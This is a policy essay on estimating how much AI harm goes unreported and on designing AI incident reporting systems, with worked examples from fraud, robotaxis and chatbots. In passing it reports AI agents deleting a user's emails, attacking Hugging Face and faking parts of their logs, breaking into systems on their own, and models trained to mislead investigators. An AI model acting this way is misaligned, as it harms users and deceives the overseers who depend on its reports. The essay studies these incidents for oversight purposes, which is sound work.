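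A regulator with 200 reports can conclude that at least 200 incidents happened only if it knows that the reports describe 200 different, real events. *Whose Risks Count?* used a language model to decide which database records described the same incident, and told it to keep records separate when unsure. That makes sense for an archive, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident, while missing a match only leaves a duplicate. For a minimum count, the regulator should instead merge doubtful pairs, because each remaining duplicate raises the count above what the regulator can prove.

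The regulator also has to decide what to count. Jiao and colleagues point out that a single product can generate many incidents. If one chatbot harms 50 children, there are 50 victims but perhaps only one fault to fix.

### Turning reports into a range

If a regulator receives *r* reports and the reporting rate is somewhere between *a* and *b*, then:

**r ÷ b ≤ true number of incidents ≤ r ÷ a**

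Suppose a regulator gets 200 reports about a hiring tool and thinks that between 5 and 20 percent of incidents are reported to it. It would then estimate the true number at between 1,000 (200 ÷ 0.20) and 4,000 (200 ÷ 0.05). The lower reporting rate gives the higher estimate because it means more incidents went unreported.

Chance widens the range a little, to roughly 900–4,600, but it matters far more when there are few reports. With only 2 reports and the same reporting rates, the true number could be anything from 2 to about 140.

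The limits on the reporting rate are usually the weakest part of this calculation. Among the nine frauds that Raval matched to customer lists, the rate of reporting to Consumer Sentinel ranged from 0.035 percent to 14 percent. A regulator with only that range to go on would estimate from 200 reports that there were between about 1,400 and 570,000 incidents. For a useful estimate, it needs a reporting rate for harms of the same kind and size. The best source is a list of affected users matched to the reports. A victim survey can also help, although survey errors are worst when the harm is rare.

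### When reports rise

A regulator can estimate a trend without knowing the reporting rate, as long as it knows how much the rate has changed:

**true growth = growth in reports ÷ growth in the reporting rate**

Suppose reports rise by half from one year to the next, from 1,000 to 1,500. If the reporting rate also grew by half, from 5 to 7.5 percent, there were 20,000 incidents in both years. If the rate stayed at 5 percent, incidents rose to 30,000. If the rate doubled to 10 percent, incidents fell to 15,000.

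Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons over time are more robust than totals because stable biases cancel out. The formula supports this, since a database that catches 1 percent of incidents every year misses nearly all of them but still gives the right growth rate. However, this depends on the reporting rate staying stable, and reporting rates can change quickly. In the year when British banks' fraud reports rose by 79 percent, the survey's estimate of fraud rose by only 11 percent. If both figures are right, the banks' reporting rate rose by about 60 percent that year.

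Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where we can test whether news-based counts follow the same trend as mandatory reports. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly numbers in the AIID and the DMV records were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing two months for slow news coverage raised it only to 0.20. They also used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

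Part of this mismatch is noise. The AIID never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, so the correlation would be weak even with a constant reporting rate. The news also favours dramatic crashes, while the DMV receives reports of minor ones too. But the AIID also missed longer-lasting changes. A statistical test found five dates when the level of collisions reported to the DMV shifted, and only two of these shifts appeared in the AIID.

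The articles behind the counts were more useful. Abraham and colleagues used them to work out when two robotaxi companies, Waymo and Cruise, started driving in California and when Cruise stopped, which explained some of the main shifts in risk. They conclude that experts can make sound judgements from incident reports even where no mandatory data exist. But they had already analysed the DMV records, so they didn't show that experts could do this without seeing such records first.

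A regulator that doesn't know how the reporting rate has changed can still put bounds on the change. Suppose it is confident that the rate has neither risen nor fallen by more than a factor of 1.5. A 50 percent rise in reports could then mean that incidents grew by anything from zero to 125 percent. But a fivefold rise in reports would mean incidents had at least tripled. Large, rapid rises in reports are therefore much better evidence of a rise in incidents than small ones.

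A regulator can estimate how the reporting rate has changed by measuring something that should rise with public attention but not with the harm itself. Shaffer Shane and colleagues did this for their collection of posts about AI scheming. Credible incidents were 4.9 times as common in the last month of the study as in the first. Over the same period, posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3, and posts that looked at first glance like reports of scheming by a factor of 1.7. If willingness to report had also grown by a factor of 1.7, real incidents would still have nearly tripled (4.9 ÷ 1.7 is about 2.9).

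The adjustment could be too large or too small. More scheming would produce more posts about scheming, so dividing by 1.7 may remove some of the real growth. But users may also have learned to take better screenshots, which would turn vague complaints into credible incidents without any change in the AI systems. The adjustment also doesn't correct for any growth in the use of AI agents.

Late reports can also make the most recent period seem to have fewer incidents than it did, as may have happened with the British scam figures. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the AIID. Mengesha and colleagues' software waits three months after a period ends before counting its incidents, which helps but still misses reports that arrive later.

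### Why a careful firm can look worse

Reporting rates probably differ more between firms than they change within one firm from year to year. Suppose two firms each run a chatbot that handles a million conversations:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share the firm finds and reports | 80% | 10% |
| Reports to the regulator | 80 | 20 |

Suppose Firm A has half as many incidents as Firm B but files four times as many reports because it searches for incidents more thoroughly. A regulator that ranked the firms by number of reports would punish the safer one, and both firms would learn to search less.

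*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the figures AI companies publish have this problem. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a number such as Anthropic's count of banned accounts partly measures how hard Anthropic looked. A company can also change how it detects and counts violations, which makes its figures hard to compare even with its own earlier ones.

To compare how many incidents the firms had, the regulator would have to divide the ratio of their reports by the ratio of their reporting rates. Firm A files 4 times as many reports as Firm B but has 8 times the reporting rate, so it has half as many incidents. If the regulator knows only that A looks harder for incidents than B does, it can't tell which firm is safer.

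Unequal reporting can also hide part of a real difference. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) studied ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rate was 0.57 cases a year per 100,000 people among those sent to the war and 0.38 among those who were not, a difference of 50 percent. The records had missed a larger share of cases among those sent to the war, and adjusting for the missing cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, a difference of 73 percent.

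Comparisons are safest for harms that outsiders would discover anyway. Two carmakers may differ greatly in how many scratched bumpers they report, but neither can easily hide a fatal crash on a public road. Such events are rare, though, so chance has a large effect on the comparison.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues' method estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and then compares their growth:

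**change in harm per exposure = growth in harm ÷ growth in exposure**

An analyst begins with a narrow question, such as how many crashes self-driving cars have per million miles on US roads in a calendar year. The question has to specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which events count, and what period it covers.

The analyst then looks for a direct measurement of each quantity. If there is none, they combine partial sources, or ask experts for a plausible range. They abstain if the experts can't agree or if the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest. When there is enough evidence, the two trends together give one of four classifications:

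| | Exposure growing | Exposure shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

"Mitigating" doesn't mean that total harm is falling.

The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means the true figure has a 95 percent chance of lying between 2 and 8 million. A computer then draws thousands of random values from these ranges and records how often each classification comes up. It counts a draw as unclassifiable if either trend is nearly flat, and it adds weight to "unclassifiable" when a trend rises in some draws and falls in others.

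The resulting weights look like measured probabilities, but they depend on uncertainty factors that the analyst chose by judgement. These are the results for the two main cases:

| | Self-driving crashes | Chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in 2024 | 537 crashes | 2.4 million failed conversations |
| Harm in 2025 | 1,021 crashes | 4 million failed conversations |
| Exposure in 2024 | 57 million miles | 4 million conversations |
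| Exposure in 2025 | 187 million miles | 12 million conversations |
| Harm per exposure | From 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles | From 60% to about 33% of conversations |
| Weight on "mitigating" | 91% | 59% |
| Weight on "unclassifiable" | 7% | 32% |
| Weight on "escalating" | 2% | 10% |

### Self-driving cars: more crashes, fewer per mile

The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the cars drove more than three times as far. The crash figures come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. Most of the crashes damaged property without injuring anyone.

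The mileage is less certain. An industry association had published running totals up to May 2025, and the team extrapolated the rest of the year from Waymo's announcements of its own miles. To scale these up to the whole industry, they estimated Waymo's share of the miles driven in two ways, as 49 percent from mileage data and 68 percent from its share of crash reports, and averaged the results. The 68 percent figure is a poor guide to mileage because it assumes that Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as other companies' cars.

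With either percentage, the estimated crash rate in 2025 is below the 2024 rate of 9.4 crashes per million miles. Using 49 percent alone gives about 234 million miles in 2025 and 4.4 crashes per million miles. Using 68 percent alone gives about 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million. The rate would have stayed the same only if the cars had driven about 109 million miles.

The conclusion holds only if companies reported the same kinds of crash in both years. Several companies may also report the same crash, which would distort the trend if duplicate reports became more or less common. A falling crash rate also does not show whether self-driving cars are safer than the human drivers they replace.

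Abraham and colleagues found a similar pattern in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The number of incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles fell, though the fall could easily have been due to chance.

### Chatbots: one company's figures stretched over two years

The chatbot case rests on much weaker evidence. In October 2025, OpenAI said that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to every chatbot and every week of 2024 and 2025, so their exposure estimate tripled only because their estimate of the number of users tripled. If people who started using chatbots in 2025 were less likely to discuss suicide than earlier users, exposure less than tripled.

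To estimate harm, the team multiplied exposure by the share of conversations that ChatGPT would handle badly. They put this share at 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. The figures come from OpenAI's own tests of successive models on "challenging" conversations.

In this case, the method gets its harm estimate by multiplying its exposure estimate by a test score, so the two estimates aren't really separate. The fall in harm per exposure is just ChatGPT's improvement on OpenAI's tests.

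Real conversations are probably easier to handle than ones chosen to be challenging. If so, the true numbers of failures were well below 2.4 million and 4 million. The trend could still be accurate, but only if the tests exaggerated failures equally for old and new models, and they may not have. OpenAI had good reason to train its newer models on conversations like those in the tests, and such training could raise test scores more than it improved ordinary conversations.

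Extending the scores to other chatbots makes only a limited difference. If a third of the conversations in 2025 were with other chatbots, and none of those chatbots had improved, about 5.1 million conversations would have failed instead of 4 million. That is 42 percent of the total, which is still lower than 60 percent.

The yearly totals also don't show how the weekly number of bad conversations changed during 2025. The team estimated that about 243 million US residents were using chatbots weekly by December 2025. They assumed that 0.15 percent of those users had a relevant conversation each week and that 8 percent of these conversations went badly, which makes about 29,000 a week. That is below the 2024 average of about 46,000 a week, even though the total for 2025 was higher than for 2024. A regulator that looked only at the yearly totals would have thought the problem was still growing.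 Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a rise and fall within a period.

The 59 percent weight on "mitigating" is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but an error in the number of users would change both by the same proportion and leave harm per exposure unchanged. In this respect, the simulation overstates the uncertainty. The greater risk is that the test scores don't reflect real conversations well, and the weight accounts for that risk only as far as the analyst allowed for it when choosing the uncertainty factors.

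### When the data are too weak

Mengesha and colleagues also abstained on wrongful arrests from face recognition, on deepfake investment scams, and on whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms were causing more data breaches. In figures from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall at large firms probably reflects changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. There was also no usable measure of exposure, because nobody counts the attacks that failed.

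The method has a separate rule that analysts who rely on an incident database alone should abstain if it has fewer than three matching incidents in either period. The AIID had only two matching chatbot incidents for 2024, so analysts following this rule could not infer any trend in chatbot harm from it alone.

Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues used a substitute: the number of stars that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They concluded that deepfake incidents had risen to a lasting higher level in March 2022, but they also say that this result describes how reporting changed relative to the availability of tools. The method is a reasonable way to look for a turning point, but it can't show how much harm each deepfake does, and the number of stars doesn't show how much people use the tools.

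Declining to estimate is useful because it shows which data are missing. An official who learns that nobody counts attempted attacks knows what data to collect, whereas a confident but arbitrary estimate might hide the gap.

### Using two lists to estimate what is missing

When two organisations record the same kind of incident independently, the overlap between their lists can reveal how many incidents both have missed. Biologists use this method to count animals. They catch some, tag them and let them go, then catch a second group and see how many have tags. If *n₁* is the number on the first list, *n₂* the number on the second and *m* the number on both, the estimated total is:

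**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Suppose a developer's list has 120 incidents, an insurer's has 90, and 30 appear on both. The developer recorded 30 of the insurer's 90 incidents, or a third. If it also recorded a third of all incidents, there were 360 in total. The two lists together contain 180 different incidents, so the other 180 are on neither list.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), which used this method on networks of causes and effects, states that its main assumption is that every case is equally likely to be captured. The two lists must also be independent, meaning that an incident on one list should be no more likely than any other to appear on the second.

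The AI incident databases fail this test because they draw on the same news. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which 200 reach the press. Two databases each pick up 100 of those 200 at random, and 50 incidents appear in both. The formula gives 100 × 100 ÷ 50 = 200, which is only the number of incidents that reached the press. The estimate misses the other 800 because the shared news source makes the overlap too large, which makes N too low.

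Real databases are likely to overlap in this way. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD monitor draw on largely the same sources, and *Whose Risks Count?* could match records between databases partly because the records cited the same articles. An estimate from these databases would at best show how many incidents had appeared in the news.

N can also be too high. Some fraud victims who get a refund from their bank see no reason to go to the police, so the bank's list and the police list would overlap too little. Missed matches also raise N. If the developer and the insurer describe incidents so differently that an analyst finds only 20 of the 30 matches, the estimate rises from 360 to 540.

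Severity also matters, because serious incidents tend to appear on every list and minor ones on none. Analysts can reduce this problem by making separate estimates for groups of similar incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) groups fatal incidents by characteristics such as time period or region, combines data from several reporting systems, and estimates both the number of unrecorded incidents and the number of people who died in them. An AI regulator would also want to estimate the number of unreported incidents separately from the harm they caused, since these incidents are probably smaller on average.

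Two-list estimates could suit AI harms that show up in unrelated sets of records. Self-driving crashes appear in companies' reports and in police or insurance records. A hospital's safety records and patients' legal claims might both include injuries from a faulty diagnostic system. The method does not suit cases where a chatbot gives bad advice to someone who tells nobody, because those cases are very unlikely to appear on either list.

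### What duplicate reports reveal

Duplicate reports, which regulators usually discard, can show how readily people report. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses them to study New York's 311 line, which residents contact about problems such as fallen trees. The paper proves that, without the duplicates, a city can't tell whether a neighbourhood has few fallen trees or its residents seldom report them.

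The first report establishes that an incident exists. After that, the city can count how often other people report the same one:

**reports per incident per day = later reports ÷ total days observed after each first report**

Suppose residents report 100 fallen branches, and the city counts further reports of each branch for 10 days after the first. It receives 50 more reports, or 0.05 per branch per day. If people report at the same rate before the first report as after it, a branch lies on the ground for an average of 20 days before anyone reports it.

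A regulator can use the same figure to estimate how many incidents nobody reports. If every branch rots or blows away after 30 days, the chance that nobody reports it in time is e^(−0.05 × 30), or about 22 percent. The 100 reported branches would then be 78 percent of the total, so there would be about 128 branches in all, about 28 of them unreported.

Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version of this method to more than 220,000 requests about New York's street trees. They estimated that people took an average of 2.2 days to report a dangerous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements or sewers, which is much harder to spot, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. Reports came three times as quickly from some neighbourhoods as from others, even for similar problems. Reporting was generally faster in richer, whiter and more densely populated areas. The researchers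 also found large differences between neighbourhoods in Chicago, but these were not always linked to the same characteristics.

The method works only if people report independently of one another. Liu and colleagues therefore removed repeat reports by the same person, and they warn that the method doesn't easily handle private problems such as bedbugs in a flat. It could suit AI harms such as a robotaxi that blocks a busy junction, or a shop's chatbot that gives every customer the same wrong refund policy. Many strangers would encounter the same fault and could each report it.

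Social media posts are much less suitable, because one person's post prompts others. More than half of the duplicate posts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed were about one incident, in which an agent deleted a user's emails. Those duplicates show that a story went viral, but give little idea of how likely users are to report an ordinary failure. Several news articles about one incident have the same weakness, since newspapers pick up each other's stories.

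Problems inside people's homes need another approach. *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data* (Boxer, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.6 million complaints about heating and hot water in New York. It used features of each building, such as the age of its boiler, to predict whether the building had a problem, and features of the neighbourhood to predict whether residents would report one. The size of a building also affects whether anyone reports a problem. If each household has a 5 percent chance of reporting a broken boiler, a building with 2 flats will produce no reports 90 percent of the time, while one with 50 flats will produce none only 8 percent of the time.

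Boxer and colleagues also examined buildings with at least one complaint to find which had fewer calls than expected for their size and the duration of the problem. The two analyses largely agreed on which neighbourhoods underreported. This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because both analyses used the same complaints.

A regulator could adapt this model to private AI failures, perhaps using the AI system's version and the type of task to predict where failures occur, and users' characteristics to predict who reports them. This is harder when the same characteristic affects both failures and reporting. If a chatbot gives worse answers in Vietnamese than in English, and Vietnamese speakers are also less likely to complain to an American agency, the number of complaints could look normal, as it nearly did for fraud in heavily Black areas.

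## Design choices for AI incident reporting

How much harm stays hidden depends partly on who a reporting system allows to report, where they can do so, and what they get in return. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made an early proposal in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). It recommended that the United States combine mandatory reports, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs, because each kind alone misses incidents. It also recommended that an independent agency investigate significant incidents.

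*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective version modelled on medicine. American drug manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about harmful reactions to their products, while doctors and patients may do so if they wish. Officials don't have to guess which harms will appear, which is useful for AI because tests before release can't reveal everything. AI companies would at first have to report only a narrow set of severe events, to keep the number of reports manageable for the agency, and anyone could report other events voluntarily. But companies might file almost no mandatory reports for years, leaving officials to learn mostly from voluntary ones, which Gailmard and colleagues say are often incomplete.

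Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identifies seven decisions that every system involves:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies accountable |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, companies, their employees, outside organisations, governments |
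| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the danger has developed | A flaw, people's exposure to it, a near miss, or actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens next | Sharing information, publishing it, an audit, or action by a regulator |

The choice of goal affects every other design choice. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both learning and accountability, because companies are reluctant to share information with an agency that might fine them. They suggest building a separate system for each goal.

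### Who should report?

The American state laws require reports from developers of the largest models, who are few and understand their own systems. Matias and Zhang wrote their memo in response to New York's RAISE Act, which selects models by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that better criteria would be how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls.

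Matias and Zhang also point out that developers can't observe incidents involving models that anyone can download. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. If somebody released a worm like that, the model's developer might know no more about it than the public. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover all the organisations that supply and deploy a system.

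The fraud evidence supports requiring deployers to report incidents, since victims are much more likely to tell a bank or a seller than the government. A shop with a faulty AI assistant will probably hear from its customers before the developer does. But a duty on every deployer would burden thousands of small businesses that know little about the software they rent. The duty could instead apply only to larger firms, or only to serious harm that the business already knows about.

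Extra reporters add more when knowledge of incidents is spread across more groups. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife that estimated 91 percent were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent. Their contribution was modest because others had already reported most of the collisions. No group seems to see AI incidents that completely, so adding users and deployers as reporters should bring in proportionally more reports.

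Bystander reports matter most when the victim can't report or doesn't recognise the harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a study of 185 reports, used a separate form for second-hand accounts. It asked how the respondent knew the affected person, whether the affected person had come to believe the AI was alive, and how their behaviour had changed. A relative may notice a delusion that the user can't, and only someone else can report a suicide. Second-hand accounts are less reliable about what the chatbot wrote, so investigators would still need the transcript.

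AI agents could also file reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes this because agents may encounter harm that the companies monitoring them can't see, such as damage on another firm's website. The proposal includes filters to stop agents from flooding officials with spurious reports. But an agent's account of its own misconduct would deserve little trust. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their logs, and Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators.

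### A public portal or automatic forwarding?

Few people would use a public portal, although it is simple to explain. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time, the manufacturer 26 percent and a government agency 10 percent. Fraud reporting follows much the same pattern.

Suppose an AI product harms 1,000 people, of whom 400 complain to the company that runs it and 50 to the regulator. A publicity campaign that doubled direct reports would bring the regulator's total to 100. If the company instead forwarded 80 percent of its complaints, the regulator would hear of at least 320 cases, with no extra effort from the victims.

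The main objection is that the company would be forwarding evidence against itself. It might label a complaint "user error" and leave it out, much as a British bank can call a scam an ordinary dispute. The rule should therefore depend on what the customer alleges, whether or not the company accepts blame. An inspector could then compare a sample of the complaints the company received with those it forwarded. Matias and Zhang also call for strong standards on conflicts of interest, which seem especially necessary here.

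Chatbot complaints can be more private than bank payments, so a company could forward only a summary and let the user decide whether to release the conversation. For minor faults, monthly counts would probably be enough. The number of reports will jump when forwarding begins, so the regulator should record how each report arrived and keep direct reports as a separate series.

A portal would still be useful for bystanders and for people who distrust the company. It needn't belong to a new AI agency. The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then passes each to the right agency. In cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 separate reporting requirements. Gailmard and colleagues would send reports of AI failures to existing systems where possible, so a report about a faulty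 diagnostic device would go to the FDA. This uses expertise the government already has, but if an agency records only "device failure", its records won't show that AI was involved. Every agency would need to use the same method to identify the AI system in its records.

### What should the reporter get back?

Fraud victims mostly report where they hope to recover money, and companies can pay refunds while regulators usually can't. Requiring AI companies to consider a refund or correction when someone complains would give people a reason to report, and the regulator would learn of these cases when companies forwarded the complaints. However, refunds also attract complaints about things that aren't failures of the AI. British banks had a similar problem when they offered refunds.

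Redress is harder to get when the victim isn't a customer. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, so when an agent breaks into a system on its own, it may be unclear whether anyone is responsible. A small company attacked this way could spend days documenting the attack and get nothing in return.

Giving reporters a useful answer costs an agency less than giving them redress. The agency could send a receipt and later tell the reporter if the product had changed. It couldn't promise to investigate every case, and a vague promise might disappoint people more than an honest statement that it only looks for patterns. The fraud evidence that money encourages reporting is far stronger than the evidence that answers do, so an agency could test the effect of answers by sending updates to a random half of reporters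 and comparing how many in each half report again.

Companies may also want something in return for reporting. Gailmard and colleagues suggest giving them industry-wide data, comparisons with their peers or technical help. Companies that see little benefit may not join a scheme or may leave it. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a confidential scheme for reporting close calls, which was modelled on the one for pilots and, like it, run by NASA. Wei and Heim report that some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective.

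### How much should the form ask?

New York's RAISE Act requires a short incident report. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they must explain why the event meets a legal definition that lawyers dispute, and most everyday harm won't meet that definition.

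Sidhu and colleagues offer a much more detailed template. Its compulsory fields include the AI model's name and version, its intended use, who or what the incident affected, and the suspected causes. Optional fields cover the system's architecture, its safeguards and how independently it operated. An engineer could fill in most of these fields, but a customer of an online shop probably doesn't know which company made the shop's chatbot, let alone which version it was.

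Small losses at each question add up. If each compulsory question made 3 percent of the remaining people give up, 86 percent would finish a form with 5 questions and 47 percent would finish one with 25. The 3 percent is invented, but the effect of a longer trip on complaints in Chicago suggests that small obstacles matter and may discourage some groups more than others.

The public form could therefore ask only what happened, when, which product was involved, what harm it did and how to contact the person reporting it. A further question, "Who else have you told?", would be worth adding because the answers would help officials find duplicates and estimate how many incidents other organisations know about.

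The company can supply the technical details later, partly from its logs. CSET recommended exploring automated data collection for this purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests asking for more documentation as severity increases, and Wei and Heim suggest that companies file a brief notice of a severe incident first and add their findings later. Short reports make it harder to learn from near misses, though, because the explanation of a near miss is usually more valuable than knowing that it happened.

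### What should be confidential?

Anonymity protects reporters but prevents follow-up questions. Confidential reporting, where the agency knows who the reporter is but doesn't tell anyone else, is probably better for most people. An employee who fears dismissal may still need to report anonymously.

The greater worry for companies is a lawsuit. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts couldn't obtain the report, though they may not do so in practice. Firms that expect litigation also sometimes keep fewer records, which can leave less to report. A duty to preserve logs would limit this.

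Keeping incident reports completely secret would waste much of the information in them. The FDA publishes its database of drug reactions, and outside researchers have searched it for dangerous drug combinations. Gailmard and colleagues also describe a partnership between academics and regulators that found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had missed. All 11 reporting systems they compared release at least some data to the public.

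An AI regulator could publish a record of each incident without the reporter's name, and withhold technical details until companies had fixed the weakness. Whether to name the companies is harder to decide, because customers have an interest in knowing, but raw counts would make the firms that search hardest for incidents look worst. The regulator could name companies in confirmed cases of serious harm and otherwise publish totals by type of product.

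### Asking the public about harm from AI

Any reporting system will miss incidents, and a regular victim survey could show how many. Two large surveys have asked the public about harm from AI, but neither was designed to measure a reporting rate.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 of the 5,650 people invited from a randomly recruited British panel in October and November 2024. It oversampled people with low incomes or poor digital skills, and Black and Asian people. It found that 67 percent of the public said they had experienced some form of AI-generated harm a few times, and 39 percent many times. The most common kinds were false information (61 percent), financial fraud (58 percent) and deepfakes (58 percent).

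The sample is good, but many of the 58 percent counted in the fraud figure were probably thinking of scam messages or adverts they had seen. They can hardly all have lost money to AI, since only about 6 percent of adults in England and Wales experience fraud of any kind in a year.

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with some funding from the consultancy KPMG. They gave respondents a definition of AI and randomly assigned each a topic, such as generative AI or AI in healthcare. IT Brief Australia reports that two in five noted negative impacts, including misinformation, inaccurate results and less human contact. For Australia, Melbourne Business School gives an average of 37 percent who had "personally experienced or observed" such outcomes.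 This figure can't be converted into a number of incidents because it includes what people observed, and many people can observe the same deepfake.

In a survey that measured harm, interviewers would ask respondents what had happened to them in the past year, what they lost and whom they told. Interviewers would ask about events before mentioning AI, since respondents may not know that an AI system was involved, and would check the descriptions for false positives.

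Such a survey would still miss harms that victims never notice, and it would find few victims of rare harms, if any. If a harm affects 1 percent of adults a year, a survey of 5,000 people should find about 50 victims. If 10 of them had told the regulator, the estimated reporting rate would be 20 percent, give or take 11 points, which is rough but useful. If the harm affects one person in 10,000, the same survey will probably find no victims.

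### Checking logs and publishing usage

Inspectors can use company logs to find harm that users never noticed. Suppose an inspector reads a random 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million conversations and finds 20 with dangerous advice. The total would then be about 200,000, with a plausible range of 120,000 to 310,000. If users had complained to the company about 1,000 of them, the reporting rate would be about 0.5 percent. If the inspector found none in the sample, there could still be as many as 30,000 in total.

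The inspector has to choose the sample, because a company could otherwise pick weeks with few incidents. The logs must also be trustworthy, and Hoefer notes that the new federal guidance recommends logs that are hard to tamper with. The loss of privacy is a serious drawback, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell an official. Removing names helps, but a long conversation can still identify someone. Logs also don't record what happened after the conversation ended, and a downloaded model may have no central logs.

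Usage figures would be relatively cheap to collect. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that incident reports reveal little about the size of a risk without such figures, including how often people make particular kinds of request. Companies may regard this information as a trade secret. Publishing rounded quarterly counts of conversations or agent tasks, for each product and broad type of use, would reveal less to competitors, and researchers would not have to extrapolate from one company's figures to the whole industry.

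Mengesha and colleagues point out that no validated methods exist for monitoring AI systems after release. A regulator could start with one common harm, measure it with both a survey and a log audit in the same year, and check whether the results agree.

### Is fraud the wrong comparison?

Fraud consists of millions of fairly similar events, and officials need to know how many there are and whom they affect. The AI incidents that worry governments most are rare, unlike one another and potentially catastrophic, so an estimate of their prevalence may be close to useless.

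If regulators expect an AI catastrophe about once every 20 years, they have a 61 percent chance of seeing none in a decade, even if companies report everything. If new rules halved the risk, that chance would rise to 78 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the rules had worked. A thorough investigation of one near miss could reveal a broken safeguard within weeks.

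Aviation and nuclear power look like better models for AI incident reporting. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, and it lets outside experts take part. Wei and Heim think these features make companies more willing to cooperate. GovAI observes that even the limited, voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, although they left important questions open.

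This objection seems right for catastrophic risk. A regulator worried about agents escaping from tests should hire investigators before statisticians. But aviation also counts incidents, as the study of wildlife collisions shows. Near misses are too numerous to all be investigated. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 percent did major harm. Counts can help investigators choose among near misses by showing which kinds are becoming more common.

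The aviation and nuclear models may not transfer easily either. Pilots' unions help run some of the FAA's voluntary programmes, and AI companies have almost no unions. Nuclear regulators know where every reactor is, but anybody can run a downloaded AI model without a regulator knowing. Much of the harm from AI, such as bad advice from chatbots, biased decisions and deepfake scams, is also common, often small and easy to miss, which makes it much more like fraud than like a plane crash or a nuclear accident.

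### Which purposes need complete counts?

| Purpose | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Discovering a new kind of failure | One credible report |
| Finding and fixing the cause | A few detailed reports, with logs, including near misses |
| Preventing a catastrophe | Independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses |
| Punishing a company for an incident | Strong evidence about that incident |
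| Deciding which harms deserve most money and staff | Estimated totals, with known reporting rates |
| Judging whether a product is becoming safer | Counts over time, changes in the reporting rate, and usage figures |
| Compensating everyone affected | A complete list of victims |

A regulator needs a complete list of incidents only for compensation, and the company's logs are a better source for that list than complaints. To set priorities or follow a trend, a regulator can use a small share of incidents if it has a good estimate of how large that share is. A survey of 5,000 people may improve that estimate more than another 50,000 complaints would.

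Accountability needs few reports but clear rules about which ones are compulsory. Wei and Heim cite research on American states that made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. Identity theft complaints fell by 10.1 percent on average, perhaps because firms became more careful. Complaints are an imperfect measure of identity theft, but such a law seems unlikely to make victims less willing to complain. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thief had taken the encryption key. Where states closed that loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

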